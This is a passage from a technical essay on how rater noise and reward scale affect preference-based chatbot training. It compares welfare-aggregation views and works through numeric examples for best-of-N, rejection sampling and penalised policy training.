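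Psychologists often define a noticeable step as one that people detect 75% of the time. In a logit, such a step is a reward gap of log(3)/α, or about 1.1/α, so two answers with a reward gap of r are αr/1.1 steps apart. A system that follows Edgeworth's rule therefore pursues the standardised gap. In the 60/40 example, choosing X over Y moves each member of the majority up 0.37 steps and each member of the minority down 2.7, so the system chooses Y.

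Argenziano and Gilboa support the rule with the example of a disabled driver, who notices every hundred metres between the parking space and the door when others might not. They also discuss a case where the rule seems unfair, because it gives the better of two wines to a connoisseur who can tell them apart rather than to a novice who can't. They reply that novices can learn, so over a longer period it may be worth giving them some of the good wine. That reply doesn't help much with raters, because someone who compares answers carelessly at the end of a shift has a low scale in the data but may notice every fault when they need the chatbot's help themselves.

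Another approach is to give everyone an equal say. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends doing this by rescaling each person's utilities to have the same variance. If a person's scale is constant, it cancels when an analyst divides that person's standardised gaps by the standard deviation of those gaps, so the analyst doesn't need to know anyone's noise. If X and Y are the only options, both groups end up with gaps of the same size, and X wins. However, a person who cares more about everything counts for no more than anyone else.

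According to Nebel's comment on Harsanyi's theorem, the philosopher John Broome thinks that judgements about whose benefit counts for more are themselves the basis for comparing people's well-being. If so, a developer can't look up the right weights and then apply them, because deciding on the weights is how the developer makes the comparison.

Each of these positions adds a moral premise to the choice data. Argenziano and Gilboa say that consumer choices alone are enough to compare people, but this is true only if one accepts their axiom.

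### From scores to answers

How much the scale matters also depends on what the system does with the scores. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying all the scores on a prompt by 0.25 doesn't change which answer it picks. If half of a chatbot's answers are good and half are poor, then with N = 4 the user sees a good one 94% of the time, whether the raters found the prompt easy or hard. For the same reason, best-of-N is unaffected by real differences in the strength of preferences, and selects just as strictly between two greetings as between a safe dose and a dangerous one.

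This holds only within a prompt. In rejection sampling, which Lambert covers together with best-of-N, the developer scores the chatbot's answers and fine-tunes it on the good ones. The prompt's scale again has no effect if the developer keeps the best answer to every prompt, but it matters if the developer keeps only answers that score at least 0.5 above their prompt's average. Suppose good and poor answers are equally common and truly differ by 2. On a clear prompt, with a scale of 1, the good answers score 1 above average and are kept. On a prompt with a scale of 0.25, a fixed-scale reward model scores them only 0.25 above average, so the developer discards them and the chatbot is never trained on that prompt.

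Policy training with a penalty uses the size of the gap directly. Dividing the formula for the best policy at A by the same formula at B gives

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/λ).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/λ). With a true gap of 1, a scale of α = 0.25 and λ = 0.5, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4 if the system uses r and e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 if it uses αr.

| Share of better answers before training | After training on r | After training on αr |
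|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 62% |
| 10% | 45% | 15% |

Lowering λ to 0.125 would restore the factor of 7.4 on this prompt. But on a clear prompt with the same true gap and a scale of 1, the factor would be about 3,000, and the penalty would hardly restrain the chatbot. A single λ can correct for noise that is the same on every prompt, but not for noise that varies between prompts.

With a penalty, the order of the answers alone is therefore not enough to determine how the chatbot will behave. But Aouad and colleagues point out that if the reference model already gives better answers a higher probability, training on any rewards that rank the answers correctly will at least keep the better answers more probable.

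### When caution on noisy prompts is useful

Training on αr makes the chatbot change less on prompts where raters were inconsistent. This is reasonable if the request was too vague to have a best answer, or if people disagree about values. For example, a 56% majority on a contested political question is a poor reason for a chatbot to take that side seven times out of eight.

The same caution is harmful when a quality is important but hard to judge, such as whether a long answer about a child's medicine gives the correct dose.

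Developers have a partial remedy in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert says this method improves performance on tasks with checkable answers, whereas preference training is mostly concerned with style. If a program can check a proof, nobody has to infer the value of correctness from raters who struggled to follow it, but a program usually can't check advice to a worried parent.

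Lack of evidence is a better reason for caution than a low scale. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives limits on reward optimisation with a finite number of comparisons. With noisy labels, these limits depend on the temperature divided by the spread of the true rewards. A noisy prompt whose answers differ greatly in quality can therefore be as easy to learn from as a less noisy prompt whose answers differ little.

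In the 56% vote example, suppose the developer knows that the scale is 0.25. With 100 votes, the estimated gap of 1 has a standard error of 0.81. The factor of 7.4 could easily be 1.5 or 37, so acting on it would be rash. With 10,000 votes, the standard error is 0.08 and the factor is probably between 6 and 9. But αr is 0.25 in both cases, so training on it is equally cautious however many votes the developer collects.

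Shrinkage makes a system cautious, but less so as evidence accumulates. If true gaps on such prompts have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.61 with 100 votes but only to 0.99 with 10,000, and the factor rises from 3.4 to 7.3. Pessimistic best-of-N, which penalises an answer for its margin of error, also becomes less cautious with more data.

### The case for keeping one temperature

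All of this assumes the developer knows the scale, which they can't infer from choices alone. A developer who keeps one temperature doesn't have to decide which features affect only the noise, so they can't mistake a weak preference for a noisy one. They also have one less part of the reward model to explain and check.

A fixed temperature also avoids a hidden reweighting of people. Suppose a developer fits one shared reward to the 60/40 population and gives each group its own positive scale. The best fit ranks Y higher and sets the majority's scale to zero, as happened to the raters who liked detail. The pooled fit also ranks Y higher, but the majority's votes still reduce Y's lead. The pooled fit does not count everyone's preferences equally either.

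Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey offer a more principled defence of relying on choices alone. They propose averaging people's choice probabilities instead of their utilities. In the 60/40 example, a planner who weighted everyone equally would pick X 38% of the time. They derive the rule from a version of the Pareto principle, which requires the planner to choose one option more often than another if everyone else does, and at least twice as often if everyone else does that. However strong people's preferences really are, a rule that gives every group some weight achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible average utility, while maximising an average based on a guessed utility scale can do arbitrarily badly.

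A pooled Bradley–Terry reward with λ = 1 produces the same 38% if the chatbot starts out equally likely to give X or Y. One can then defend the fixed temperature as a way to reproduce people's choices, even if it doesn't measure how much they care. But reproducing choices is a poor goal when they contain errors. If 62% of raters pick the correct dose, a chatbot that matches them will recommend the wrong one 38% of the time.

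The main reply to the case for one temperature is that using a single temperature is also an assumption about noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the curve connecting reward gaps to choice probabilities encodes the noise, and that different noise structures lead to different objectives. Fixing the scale reduces the number of parameters by assuming that the scale is equal everywhere. In the 60/40 example, this amounts to assuming that the minority cares seven times as much as the majority.

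Being unsure about the scale doesn't justify setting it to 1 either. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a 56% vote reflects a gap of 1 with a scale of 0.25 or a gap of 0.25 with a scale of 1. The training objective is linear in the reward, so the best policy uses the average of the two gaps, 0.625. With λ = 0.5, that multiplies the odds of the better answer by 3.5. Fixing the scale at 1 gives a factor of 1.6, which would be right only if the developer were certain that the raters' preference was as weak as a gap of 0.25.
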